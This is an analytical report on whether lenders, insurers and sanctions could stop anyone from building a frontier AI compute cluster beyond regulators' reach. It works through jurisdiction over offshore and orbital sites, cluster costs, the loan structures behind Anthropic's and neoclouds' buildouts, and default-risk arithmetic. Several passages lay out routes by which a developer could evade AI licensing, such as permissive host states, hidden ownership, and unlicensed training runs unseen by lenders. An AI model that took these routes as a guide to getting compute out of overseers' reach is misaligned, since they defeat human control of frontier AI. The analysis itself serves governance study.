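# Whether Finance, Insurance and Sanctions Can Prevent a Frontier AI Cluster Outside Regulation

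## What an ungoverned frontier cluster is and why it might be impossible to finance

A frontier cluster is a group of AI chips large enough to train or run the most capable AI models. In late 2026 that means about a gigawatt of computing power, which costs tens of billions of dollars. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) reports that a gigawatt site draws as much electricity as around a million American homes and that its cooling equipment is large enough to measure in satellite photographs. A government that wants to regulate advanced AI therefore has a physical site to find and inspect, if its officials can reach the site or fine its owner.

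A developer who dislikes the rules on frontier AI might build a cluster outside their reach. The usual candidates are a small state with light regulation, a platform at sea, and a constellation of satellites. But very few firms or people can pay for a gigawatt cluster themselves, and most of the banks, funds and insurers that could share the cost answer to regulators in a few large economies. If those institutions stay away, perhaps nobody can build the cluster, and governments could keep frontier AI inside their rules without using force.

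### Whose rules a cluster escapes

An ungoverned cluster is a frontier cluster whose owners have placed it, or arranged its ownership, so that nobody can enforce a given set of AI rules on it. The definition is empty until someone says which rules. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows why. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts it at 81,000 H100-equivalents, a unit of computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. An American inspector has no business there. But China governs Horinger as fully as the United States governs a site in Texas, and Beijing could close it if it chose. Relative to American rules the site is ungoverned; relative to Chinese rules it is an ordinary domestic facility. (It is also too small to count as a frontier cluster, with about an eighteenth of the capacity of the largest American site.)

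Suppose the United States and its allies required a license for every large training run. A developer who wanted to avoid the license could look for a permissive host state, one that has no such rule and wants the business. A permissive host state that tries to attract foreign customers with light regulation is a data haven. Its government may have no dispute with the licensing countries and may depend on them for trade and banking, so it might yield to pressure.

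A state that rejects the rules is a different case. It considers the license a bad idea or a foreign plot, and it may have the courts, banks and engineers to act on that view. Horinger is an example. The developer there still operates under a government, but that government refuses to recognize the license, so the company has no reason to fear it.

That leaves the high seas and orbit, which belong to no state. People who call them lawless are usually thinking only of territory, which is one of the two main grounds on which a state can claim authority.

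### Territory and nationality

The territorial principle allows a state to regulate conduct that happens on its soil or has substantial effects there. The nationality principle allows a state to regulate its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad. If an American company runs a data center in Kenya, Kenya may regulate the company under the first principle and the United States may do so under the second.

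How often the second ground applies to data centers was largely guesswork until Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) listed 775 data center projects outside the United States in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* The projects, some finished and some only planned, represent $360 billion of investment. The researchers searched 193 countries, found projects in 123, and recorded each one's operator, meaning whoever ran the site or sold cloud services from it. Since few owners publish chip counts, they used investment value as a stand-in for computing capacity.

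| Operator | Share of projects | Share of value | Share of AI projects | Share of AI value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| From the host country (neither of the above) | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| From another foreign country | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies thus run fewer than a fifth of the projects but account for about half of the money, because their projects are bigger. Richardson and colleagues combined this with an estimate by Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. Adding 48% of the remaining 46% gives 76% over which the United States could claim jurisdiction, either because the capacity is in the country or because an American company runs it. Using the AI share of 56% instead gives 80%.

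These numbers are uncertain. More than a third of the value has no known operator, and the calculation treats all of that as beyond American reach. Among projects with a known operator, American firms hold about 75% of the value; if the unknown ones follow the same pattern, the total rises to about 88%. Poor public data on China have the opposite effect, making the total too high. The data also stop in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the present building boom. For example, Epoch AI lists a site in the United Arab Emirates where construction began only in 2025. The Emirati company G42 owns the site, which is planned to reach 2 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2028.

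A claim of jurisdiction is also some way from control. Whether a government can actually make an operator hand over records or switch off a customer depends, as Richardson and colleagues point out, on its power to enforce, on the company's cooperation and on agreements with the host country. And 52% of the value outside the United States has no identified American operator at all. For that part they see few regulatory backups to export controls, the rules on who may receive given goods or technology. (Every AI project for which they could find chip information used American-designed chips.)

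Finance could be such a backup. Banks and insurers have a nationality too, so a government can give its own banks and insurers orders about a cluster abroad, even if the operator is foreign and the government's officials are not allowed on the site.

### Whether orbit and the sea lie outside the law

In early February 2026, SpaceX asked the American communications regulator for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would do computing in orbit. In *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026), a JURIST commentary, Vishal Sharma argues that such machines would become "Legal Ghost Ships", beyond the reach of any audit or subpoena. Sharma reasons that no court can seize an orbiting server, no inspector can board one, and the state that launched it has no treaty duty to enforce other countries' privacy laws. LaRivee and Petit's *In space, everyone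 can hear you stream* (2026) also warns that "the skies could become a tax haven for data", because no treaty settles who owns data in orbit or how companies may move it between their systems.

Both pieces include facts that answer their own concerns, at least about AI rules. LaRivee and Petit note that the 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes governments responsible for what their companies launch, and Sharma concedes in the JURIST commentary that the United States keeps "jurisdiction and control" over a SpaceX satellite. Tokos (2026), in *Orbital data centers' feasibility gap is a governance risk*, names the agencies already at work: the Federal Communications Commission licenses the radio spectrum, the Federal Aviation Administration oversees launches, and a third agency coordinates with the rest of government. Tokos complains that these agencies work in silos, which presupposes that regulators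 already exist.

A European or Indian regulator would struggle to reach an American orbital cluster, but an American regulator could act through SpaceX's Texas offices, employees, bank accounts and constant need for launch permits. Putting chips in orbit therefore gains a company nothing against its own government. To escape that government's rules, it would have to find another launching state, which would again be one that is permissive or rejects the rules.

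Fewer people advocate building data centers at sea. Chin, Zhang and Venkateshkumar (2026), in *Computing at Sea*, make an engineering case for floating and underwater data centers and discuss the law only briefly. Coastal states have special economic rights out to 200 nautical miles, and the article describes their jurisdiction over computers in those waters as legally untested in most places. It recommends that operators keep regulated data on land and use the offshore sites for work such as AI training, "unconstrained by sovereignty obligations". Those obligations are privacy and data-residency laws, which require certain personal data to stay in certain countries. They don't apply to a training run that uses no such data, whether on land or at sea, but a licensing rule that applied to the company doing the training would still cover it.

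The legal gap is probably narrower than "untested" suggests. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea gives coastal states exclusive jurisdiction over artificial islands, and installations that serve economic purposes, in their exclusive economic zones. Beyond those zones, a ship is under the jurisdiction of the state whose flag it flies. Today's data centers at sea are also tiny. Microsoft's experimental capsule off Scotland, the best-documented example, held 864 servers in 12 racks.

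### What a gigawatt costs

Published cost estimates for a one-gigawatt cluster run from about $30 billion to $60 billion, partly because they define the gigawatt differently. Server power is what the AI servers draw. IT power includes the rest of the computing equipment and is about 1.14 times server power. Facility power also includes cooling and electrical losses and is roughly 1.2 to 1.4 times IT power. A gigawatt of facility power therefore supports fewer chips than a gigawatt of server power, and costs less.

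In November 2025 Epoch AI estimated a cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion was for computing hardware and $14 billion for buildings, electrical and cooling equipment, labor and land. Per gigawatt of facility power, the cost was closer to $30 billion. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, as of December 2026, gives $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for construction. The lower figure is almost certainly the same estimate in another unit rather than a fall in cost, since 44 divided by 1.14 is 38.6.

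The broker Bernstein's estimate was lower, at $35 billion per gigawatt, as summarized in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Bernstein started from a single rack of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, at $3.4 million for the computing hardware and $2.5 million for the rack's share of the building, power and cooling. Nvidia had told investors $50–60 billion. Bernstein attributed the higher figure to future chip generations, which would cost more per rack and per gigawatt.

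Later figures support Bernstein's estimate. SiliconANGLE's *Five thoughts on Nvidia's quarter* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Nvidia put its revenue per gigawatt at roughly $18 billion for the older Hopper chips, $25 billion for Grace Blackwell and about $40 billion for the new Vera Rubin. Moving from Grace Blackwell to Vera Rubin thus adds $15 billion, which brings Bernstein's $35 billion to $50 billion, the bottom of Nvidia's range. Foxconn, which builds the racks, estimated up to $47 billion for a gigawatt of Vera Rubin, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. In October Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, put the cost at about $50 billion, including the site, power, buildings and cooling, according to EconoTimes' *Huang Says Telecom Infrastructure Could Support Distributed AI Networks*.

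Epoch AI applies the same rate to old and new sites because chip cost per watt has stayed almost flat. Nvidia's revenue figures suggest that the cost will not stay flat. For a cluster planned now with the newest chips, $50 billion is the safer estimate.

The largest site that Epoch AI knows of is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with 1,246 megawatts of IT power and 1.475 million H100-equivalents. It belongs to SpaceXAI, formed when SpaceX merged with Musk's AI company xAI. At $38 billion per gigawatt, Colossus 2 comes to about $47 billion. In August, when the site was smaller, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) valued it at $35.8 billion and projected $58 billion for early 2027. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count.

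### The argument in five premises

A builder that doesn't have $50 billion can raise it as debt or equity. The builder must repay debt with interest whether or not the cluster earns anything. Equity investors put in money for a share of the ownership. They are paid only after the lenders, and they lose money first if the project fails. Lenders often also ask for collateral, which is property they can seize and sell if the builder stops paying.

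They also want the property insured. An insurer promises to pay for losses such as fire or storm damage in return for a regular premium. Few insurers want to cover a site worth tens of billions alone, so they buy reinsurance, in which another company takes on part of the risk for part of the premium.

Governments restrict whom all these institutions may serve. Sanctions forbid dealings with listed people, companies or countries, and often freeze any of their assets within the government's reach. Anti-money-laundering rules require banks to identify their customers, find out where the money comes from, and report anything suspicious. Legislators didn't design either tool for AI, but both can stop a payment for chips as easily as a payment for weapons.

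With these terms in hand, the case that nobody could finance an ungoverned cluster goes as follows:

1. Almost nobody holds the cost of a frontier cluster in cash.
2. Outside money, and the insurance it requires, comes from regulated institutions.
3. Those institutions will refuse an ungoverned cluster, or their governments can make them refuse.
4. The substitutes for them are too small or too expensive.
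5. Those who could pay alone have too much within regulators' reach to risk it.

Premises 2 to 4 deal with builders who need other people's money, and premise 5 deals with those who don't. Premise 1 only settles how many builders are in the second group. If it were false, the conclusion could still be true as long as premise 5 held for every rich builder, but that condition is hard to meet. The conclusion allows no exceptions, so one willing billionaire or one determined treasury is enough to make it false. A more modest conclusion, that finance makes ungoverned clusters rarer, smaller and later, would still hold despite a few exceptions.

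On premise 1, even the richest technology companies are now spending close to the limit of their income. In June 2026 a study listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* found that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. But those firms are building many sites at once, so the finding does not mean that Microsoft could not pay for one. The premise also holds only at the frontier. The largest site in September 2024 had 100,000 H100-equivalents. At the cost per unit of Colossus 2 in August 2026, the same capacity would cost a little over $3 billion, which many more people could afford.

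Premise 2 does not specify who regulates the lenders. Chinese banks, for example, are regulated by Beijing. The premise supports the argument when the governments that wrote the AI rules also supervise the lenders. That is likely for a cluster in a small permissive state, whose own banks could not lend a tenth of the sum, and for one on a ship or in orbit, whose owner would seek capital in the same few markets as everyone else. If a large state rejects the rules and has its own banks and insurers, premise 2 may be true but not support the argument.

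Premise 3 contains two separate claims. The first is that lenders might refuse for commercial reasons, because a cluster that a government could cut off at any moment is poor security for a loan. A high enough interest rate might overcome that reluctance. The second is that a government might order lenders to refuse, in which case a higher rate wouldn't help. But someone would have to draft the order, and the bank would have to be able to tell that a loan to an unremarkable-sounding holding company will pay for chips on a barge. Premise 4 also depends on how much the cluster costs. Private fortunes and lenders outside the regulated system could be far too small to fund a $50 billion cluster but large enough to fund a $3 billion one.

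Premise 5 differs from the others because it concerns what rich builders would choose to do. SpaceXAI could not easily run an ungoverned cluster while its largest site is in Tennessee, where a court can enforce its orders. But an owner with that much to lose is deterred only while the threat is believable and the potential loss exceeds the expected gain. Someone who expected a decisive advantage from a single unlicensed training run might accept losing everything in Tennessee, regardless of the price of a gigawatt.

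## Why lenders pay for AI data centers, and what an ungoverned one could not offer them

A company that trains frontier models can persuade others to buy a cluster and rent it to the company in return for a long-term promise to pay. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is the best-documented example. In November 2025 it announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, although its annualized revenue (recent revenue projected over a full year) was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt to that buildout, of which $34.5 billion pays for chips and $15.2 billion for buildings.

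Premise 2 is that outside money of this kind comes from regulated institutions. The Anthropic loans are a good test because enough of their terms are public to show who lent and what the lenders asked for in return.

### The loan for Anthropic's chips

Anthropic wanted more than a gigawatt of TPUs, the AI chips that Google develops with the chip company Broadcom. It could not simply borrow the price. Anthropic has no credit rating, banks would not lend it that much, and neither Google nor Broadcom wanted to own the hardware, according to The Decoder's *Google moves billions in Anthropic chip risk off its balance sheet*, which relays reporting by the Financial Times. The parties arranged the purchase like this:

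1. Anthropic committed to lease the chips for five years.
2. A special purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to own one project's assets, contracts and debts, borrows the money. Its name is AI XPV Platform.
3. The lenders pay out in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as racks of chips arrive. They expect to have paid about $24 billion by summer 2027.
4. The vehicle buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic, then uses the rent to pay interest and repay the debt.
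5. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the racks, and Broadcom covers part of any loss that remains.

The staged payments keep the debt roughly in line with the value of the equipment the lenders could seize. The vehicle holds the lease, the racks and the debt together, so a lender can see exactly what income and property back the loan. The Next Web (2026) contrasts this structure with an unsecured bet on a company that was not yet profitable.

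The lenders divided the debt into three tranches, which are groups of loans with different claims on the same income.

| Tranche | Amount | Interest | Place in the queue | Broadcom's backstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | US Treasury yield plus 1 point | Ahead of B | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Ahead of B | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | Behind A1 and A2 | No |

A backstop is a stronger company's promise to cover lenders' losses if the customer stops paying. Broadcom described this one in its quarterly report, without naming the customer. Its exposure, at most $29 billion, rises as the racks go into service and falls as the customer pays rent. If the customer defaults, Broadcom can reduce what it owes by taking over the lease or having the racks sold. Broadcom takes this risk because it profits from every rack the vehicle buys.

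The A2 lenders accept 2.75 points less interest than the B lenders because A2 has two advantages: Broadcom protects it, and the vehicle repays it first. If Broadcom withdrew, the A2 lenders would still have $4.5 billion of B debt beneath them to absorb losses, so they would presumably ask for less than B's 8.5%. Broadcom's promise must then be worth less than the full 2.75 points, though we can't work out how much less from these figures. Epoch AI therefore treats the gap as an upper bound. On A2's $24 billion, that means the promise saves at most $660 million a year.

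The bound applies only to the loan's interest rate, not to how much could be borrowed. Only 13% of the money came without Broadcom's support. If the vehicle had needed to raise all $34.5 billion without that support, it might have run out of lenders willing to accept 8.5%. The B lenders may also benefit slightly from Broadcom's presence, since the rent would continue if Broadcom took over the lease. For a builder with no backstop, finding enough lenders at any interest rate is therefore a bigger concern than paying an extra 2.75 points.

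### Loans for buildings

Anthropic is also renting space to run the chips from Fluidstack, a cloud company that leases five data centers from the companies building them. The builders use project finance, in which lenders lend to a company that owns a single project and expect repayment from that project's income. The lenders have little or no claim on the owner's other businesses. Developers have long financed power plants and toll roads this way.

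TeraWulf, a bitcoin-mining company, owns the Lake Mariner campus in western New York. In August 2025 Fluidstack signed two ten-year agreements there for just over 200 megawatts, worth $3.7 billion in rent, and Google agreed to backstop $1.8 billion of that rent. Within days Fluidstack added 160 megawatts and Google raised its commitment to $3.2 billion, as The Energy Mag's *TeraWulf, Fluidstack Expand AI Campus to 360 MW with Google’s $3.2B Backing* (2025) reports. In October TeraWulf's subsidiary borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75%.

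TeraWulf (2025) lists what the lenders received. They have first claim on the shares in the subsidiary and on substantially all of its assets, so they could take over the whole subsidiary and not just its machines. They also have a claim on a designated Fluidstack bank account. Until the buildings are complete, they hold Google's rights to buy TeraWulf shares as further security. TeraWulf also promised to provide any extra money the subsidiary needs to finish the buildings on time.

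That last promise matters because Google's backstop of each lease begins only when the lease does. A half-built data center earns no rent, and during construction the lenders depend mostly on TeraWulf. Epoch AI suggests that construction delays and the limits on Google's support explain why the debt costs as much as 7.75%.

TeraWulf's $3.2 billion debt falls due in 2030, about halfway through the leases. At the rent in the first agreements, 360 megawatts would earn roughly $670 million a year, of which $248 million would go to interest. Even before running costs, the rest would not be enough to repay the debt in time, so TeraWulf will almost certainly have to borrow again. Lenders will then be able to examine the site and its tenant again.

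The other four projects follow the same pattern, with debts ranging from $1.3 billion at 7.25% for Abernathy in Texas (Paul, Weiss, *TeraWulf Joint Venture Completes $1.3 Billion Senior Secured Notes Offering*, 2025) to $5.7 billion for Meridian Arc. Together the five have borrowed $15.2 billion for 1.43 gigawatts, or about $10.6 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI's general estimate for construction is $12 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so lenders appear to be covering most of the cost.

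Google has made similar promises elsewhere. The Decoder puts the total at ten projects with 2.4 gigawatts, and reports that Google could owe up to $44 billion if every lease defaulted. Projects with Google's support borrow at a median of 7.1%, compared with 9.3% for Nvidia-based neoclouds, which are newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. The two groups differ in other ways, so Google's promise explains only part of that gap.

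### Loans secured on chips

Neoclouds borrow against their customer contracts and the chips they own or are about to buy. Four loans from 2026 show how much the customer matters. SOFR, the benchmark for three of them, is the overnight rate for dollar loans secured by Treasury bonds. Moody's rates debt from Aaa downward, and anything below Baa3 is "speculative grade", or junk.

| Loan | Amount | Moody's rating | Interest | Customers behind it |
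|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, March | $8.5 billion | A3 | SOFR + 2.25 points on the floating-rate part | Meta |
| CoreWeave, August | $2.6 billion | Ba2 | SOFR + 5.50 points | A mixed group, on contracts averaging three years |
| Lambda, August | $926 million | Baa2 | SOFR + 3.00 points | One investment-grade company |
| Lambda, October | $1.008 billion | Baa1 | 6.78% fixed | Two investment-grade companies |

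The two loans went to the same neocloud, CoreWeave, five months apart. Contracts with Meta worth at least $19 billion back the March loan, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026), and CoreWeave called it the first loan of its kind to reach investment grade. The August loan cost 3.25 percentage points more than the March price reported in The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Lands $8.5 Billion GPU-Backed Financing in Latest AI Deal* (2026). The August loan runs for about five years, while the customer contracts average three, according to CoreWeave (2026). Lenders are therefore betting that customers will renew, or that CoreWeave will find new ones, for the last two years of the loan. Investors still sought more of the loan than was available.

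Credit conditions could have changed between March and August, so it's safer to compare loans from the same month. In August Lambda, a smaller neocloud, borrowed at 2.5 points less than CoreWeave. Lambda describes a loan secured by the servers and their income, with repayments that match the customer's payments and end in 2030. It does not attribute any discount to its own strength. The customer was apparently Nvidia. *Lambda is borrowing $917m to buy chips from its investor* (Dina, 2026) describes what is evidently the same loan at an earlier stage and notes that Nvidia is Lambda's investor, supplier and largest customer. Global Data Center Hub's *How Contracts Turn GPUs Into Investment-Grade Debt* (2026) draws the same lesson from the October loan, that lenders will treat chips like safe long-term assets if the whole loan is built around customer contracts.

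Nvidia now wants to do for its own chips what Broadcom did for Google's. In August it signed preliminary agreements with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors, with an option to backstop up to $125 billion, according to Reuters' *Private credit roundup* (2026). Two Reuters columnists argued that the arrangement exists because Nvidia's customers cannot pay for the buildout from their own balance sheets. If they are right, that is good evidence for premise 2, since even legal and fashionable projects need outside money.

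### Who the lenders are

Wells Fargo, BNP Paribas, Citi and UBS arranged the A1 tranche of the Anthropic chip loan, and Goldman Sachs, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley placed the A2 tranche with investors, according to Apollo (2026), the investment firm that led the loan. JPMorgan and the Japanese bank MUFG arranged CoreWeave's August loan. Morgan Stanley and MUFG led Lambda's, with Citizens Bank, Crédit Agricole and Wells Fargo in smaller roles, according to BCR.

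Each of these banks has a home supervisor in the United States, Europe or Japan. The Federal Reserve supervises the large American banks, the European Central Bank supervises BNP Paribas and Crédit Agricole, Swiss authorities supervise UBS, and Japanese authorities supervise MUFG.

Much of the money, though, is private credit, meaning loans that investment funds and insurers negotiate directly with a borrower, outside the public bond market. Apollo manages about $1.03 trillion and owns Athene, which sells retirement products. Broadcom (2026) names Blackstone's Credit & Insurance business as the other main investor in the chip platform. These funds face looser limits than banks on how much risk they may take. But the American ones register with the Securities and Exchange Commission, state officials supervise American insurers, and every American firm must obey American sanctions, whether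 or not it is a bank. A move from bank loans to private credit therefore makes risky lending easier, but American lenders remain under the US government's authority.

The published names are mostly arrangers and lead investors. TeraWulf's notes went to "qualified institutional buyers", a legal category for large professional investors, and the final holders could include foreign funds that answer to other governments. Premise 2 is true of everyone who organized the loans described here and probably of most of those who provided the money.

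None of these supervisors currently asks about AI licenses. The Federal Reserve checks whether a bank can survive its losses, and an insurance commissioner checks whether retirees will get their money. To use lenders against ungoverned clusters, a government would have to issue a new instruction. Until then, lenders would judge an ungoverned cluster only on its business merits, which would be poor.

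### What a lender does when a support is missing

The loans above rely on some combination of a creditworthy customer, a supplier's backstop, an enforceable lease, collateral and insurance. An ordinary project can still borrow without one of them.

CoreWeave's August loan shows that lenders will accept weaker and shorter customer contracts for a few more percentage points of interest, because they expect other customers to want the chips later. An ungoverned cluster would have far fewer potential replacements. Companies that answer to the licensing governments could not safely rent there, which excludes Meta, Nvidia and nearly every other tenant with an investment-grade rating. The most likely customer would be the cluster's own builder, so the lender would be relying on the builder's other personal or corporate wealth for repayment, rather than on the project.

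The backstop would be hard to replace. Broadcom and Google promised to cover losses on hardware they wanted to sell. Neither could openly guarantee a site that its own government was trying to close, and a chip supplier that broke export controls for one customer would put its whole business at risk. A very rich owner could give the guarantee instead, but would then be responsible for the debt.

A lease's value to a lender depends on whether a court will enforce it. Anthropic's leased chips are going to sites in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana, where lenders can sue in American courts. For a site in a small, permissive country, lenders would normally insist on a contract under English or New York law, with rent passing through a bank account in London or New York, as they do for mines and pipelines around the world. But regulators there could freeze the cluster's income, and a court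 in either city might refuse to enforce a contract whose purpose was to avoid the law.

Collateral raises similar problems. To seize the chips, a lender would need the help of the host state's courts and police, who may prefer to keep the cluster running. If the chips were on a satellite, a lender could not realistically repossess them. Chips lose value quickly even when a lender can sell them lawfully, and chips exported in breach of the rules may have no lawful buyers except at a steep discount.

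Lenders also require insurance, because a fire could destroy the collateral and the income at once. If no acceptable insurer will cover the site, a careful lender would lend nothing, or only as much as the owner could repay after a total loss.

Lenders could charge more to accept most of these gaps individually, but a single government order could open all of them at once for an ungoverned cluster. If Anthropic fails, Broadcom should still be solvent, the lease should still bind and other companies will want the racks. If the US government blacklists a cluster, however, the customer may be unable to pay, and in the same week the supplier cannot help, Western courts won't assist and resale becomes illegal.

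A simple calculation shows what that does to the interest rate. Let *p* be the chance that governments cut the cluster off within a year, *R* the share of the loan that the lender would then recover, and *r* the return on a safe loan. A lender who charges an extra margin *s* for a one-year loan breaks even when

(1 − *p*)(1 + *r* + *s*) + *pR* = 1 + *r*, which gives *s* = *p*(1 + *r* − *R*) / (1 − *p*).

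Suppose a safe loan pays 5% and the lender expects to recover a fifth of its money. These numbers are only illustrative, but the pattern would be similar with others:

| Chance of a cutoff in the year | Extra interest needed | Total interest on $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5 points | $4.7 billion a year |
| 10% | 9.4 points | $7.2 billion a year |
| 25% | 28.3 points | $16.7 billion a year |

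At a 5% risk of a cutoff, the loan looks like an ordinary neocloud loan. At 25%, the interest alone would consume a third of the cluster's price every year, which very few businesses could earn. Real lenders would probably stop lending at a risk well below 25%, because having to pay such high rates itself makes a borrower more likely to default. To deter lenders, a government therefore only needs to convince them that the chance of a cutoff is somewhere above one in ten.

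Lenders would not necessarily hold that belief. A developer could argue that no government has ever cut off an AI cluster, that the host state has good relations with Washington, and that the rules may change after the next election. Some lenders would accept this, at least for a small loan. Lenders would make this calculation only while the loan is legal.

### Whether money limits the leading labs

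Epoch AI concludes from the Anthropic deals that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier computing. The case is fairly strong, because lenders financed the same kind of deal for chips and at five building sites, and some accepted Anthropic's credit without a backstop. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone intend the chip loan to be the start of a program for more than 20 gigawatts through 2028. A Bank of America analyst quoted by Reuters thinks the program's senior debt could reach $370 billion by mid-2029.

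The chip arrangement, about 69% of the debt, closed after Anthropic's revenue had taken off. This weakens Epoch AI's claim that the buildout is a good test of investors' willingness to lend against future growth. Epoch AI bases that claim on the parties having assembled much of the financing before revenue took off. But Broadcom dates the chip arrangement to June 8, 2026, and by May Anthropic's annualized revenue had already passed $47 billion, more than five times its level at the end of 2025. The parties may have agreed the outline earlier. The building loans of late 2025 are better evidence of lending ahead of that growth, but Google backed them.

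Epoch AI also published in August, and credit conditions soon worsened. The Information published *Are GPU Loans Safe From Rising Rates?*, about the effect on loans for AI chips and data centers, when the Federal Reserve had just raised interest rates and investors expected another rise. A floating-rate loan such as CoreWeave's gets more expensive with every increase unless the borrower has bought protection against it. By late October some bonds and loans for AI infrastructure were yielding more than 10%, and bankers were struggling to pass the risk on to insurers and other investors, according to *AI债务融资激增 华尔街信贷市场开始担忧吃不消* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. The cost of insuring the debts of Broadcom, Oracle and SpaceX against default rose to levels more typical of junk-rated borrowers. This is a concern for Broadcom because the value of its backstop depends on its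 own credit.

AI shares fell sharply after the midterm elections in early November, when investors began to worry about new political obstacles to data centers. CoreWeave's bond due in 2032 pays 9.625% on its face value, but its price fell so far that a new buyer would earn over 16% (Owen 2026, *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt*, citing CNBC).

The selloff hit some borrowers much harder than others. The News International's *Huge divide comes undone as AI debt selloff starts* (2026) carries a Reuters analysis of how spreads on 110 bonds changed over three months. A spread is the extra yield that investors demand above a safe benchmark. The median spread rose by 1.18 points for data center projects and 1.78 points for Oracle, which owes far more than it generates in cash, but by only 0.15 points for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft.

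Lending continued, however. Large technology companies borrowed $67 billion between late October and November 6, bringing their total for the year to $296 billion, above the $250 billion Goldman Sachs had forecast. MarketWatch's *Data centers run on debt* (2026) reports that Goldman expects another $440 billion in 2027. Bank of America expects total AI borrowing to grow about 31% next year, with almost all of the increase coming from private credit.

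Epoch AI's conclusion still looks right for the richest technology companies, and probably right for labs backed by a rich supplier, though at a higher price. It does not apply to an ungoverned cluster. Epoch AI showed that lenders will accept a young company's promise to pay when the site is lawful, the tenant can sell its services in the world's largest markets and a company like Google shares the risk. An ungoverned cluster would meet none of these conditions. Lenders' behavior in the autumn is also a rough guide to how they would treat such a cluster. They asked for the largest increases from borrowers who depended on uncertain future income, at a time when the political threat to American data centers was slower permits and perhaps some local bans. The threat of sanctions would be much worse for a builder than either of these.

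Still, credit markets move in cycles. In August investors competed to lend to CoreWeave against three-year contracts, but in November they wanted a 16% yield to hold its bonds. A builder who approached lenders near the top of a boom might find some who underestimated the legal risk, as many underestimated the commercial risk.

### Lenders who would not refuse

The strongest argument against relying on lenders is that some of them answer to a different government. China's largest state banks are among the biggest in the world and could afford to lend $50 billion. They would still want a customer who pays and collateral they can seize, but if the site were in China, Chinese courts could enforce the lease and Chinese companies could rent the chips. Premise 2 would hold for such a deal, but that would not help enforce American rules. These loans would be available mainly to projects that Beijing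 supports. A developer who wanted to escape all governments would have little to offer a Chinese state bank, and a bank with a large dollar business would also have its own reasons to be careful.

A Western lender might also finance an ungoverned cluster without knowing it. When a company like Microsoft sells ordinary bonds, investors lend to the whole company and do not examine each site it builds. A large borrower could put some of that money into a project that no specialist lender would finance. Its lenders would not stop it, although companies with such credit have a great deal to lose at home, which premise 5 covers.

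Project finance makes it harder to hide a site's status, because lenders who pay in 16 stages want to see that each delivery of racks has arrived. A false location would have to survive these repeated checks, though a false owner or customer might go undetected for longer. The News International reported at the start of December that $13 billion of Nvidia deals by a company called Megaspeed had exposed links to Alibaba and Inspur, two Chinese technology firms. Buying chips is not the same as borrowing to buy them, but the sum is about a quarter of the price of a frontier cluster, and a bank financing the purchase would also have had to ask who was behind it.

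Lenders have little reason to look at what the chips compute. They watch rent, construction and the condition of the equipment, and a secret training run affects none of these. Unless regulators required lenders to demand proof of a license, a cluster's operator could break the rules for years without giving them any cause for concern.

A developer could also build an ordinary, licensed data center in a friendly country whose government withdraws from the AI rules after the lenders have paid. Loan contracts commonly require the borrower to obey the law, so lenders could declare a default, stop any further payments and call on any guarantees. But they could not switch off the machines without the host government's help. They would have more influence if the debt fell due in a few years and the owner needed to borrow again, as TeraWulf will in 2030. But an owner who wanted the cluster for one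 large training run could finish well before the debt fell due.

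## Chip depreciation and the yearly cost of staying at the frontier

A builder who raises $50 billion, whether from careless lenders or a private fortune, can buy one generation of chips, but the companies at the frontier keep buying. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year, as Fitzgerald reports in *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Premise 1 is that almost nobody has enough cash to pay for a frontier cluster. That cost includes both the first cluster and the continued spending needed to keep it at the frontier.

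### Turning a price into a yearly cost

Suppose a machine costs *P* and earns the same amount *A* at the end of each year for *n* years, after which it is worthless. An investor who requires a return of *r* a year values the payment in year *t* at *A* / (1 + *r*)^*t* today. The *n* payments together are then worth *A*(1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*) / *r*, and the investor breaks even when that equals *P*. Rearranging gives

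*A* / *P* = *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*).

This ratio is the capital recovery factor, the share of its price that an asset must earn each year to repay that price with the required return. In an example from UL Renewables' *Capital Recovery Factor*, a 7% return over five years gives a factor of 0.2439, so five yearly payments of $243.90 repay a $1,000 loan.

Epoch AI uses the factor in a model of a typical site with one gigawatt of IT power, owned by a large American cloud company. It applies 0.24 to servers and network equipment and 0.13 to buildings, which last longer. The site costs $8.5 billion a year, or $8.5 million per megawatt. About $7.8 billion of that comes from applying the two factors to the construction costs given earlier ($26 billion for servers and networks, $12 billion for the rest). Electricity adds about $0.6 billion at the model's price and average level of use.

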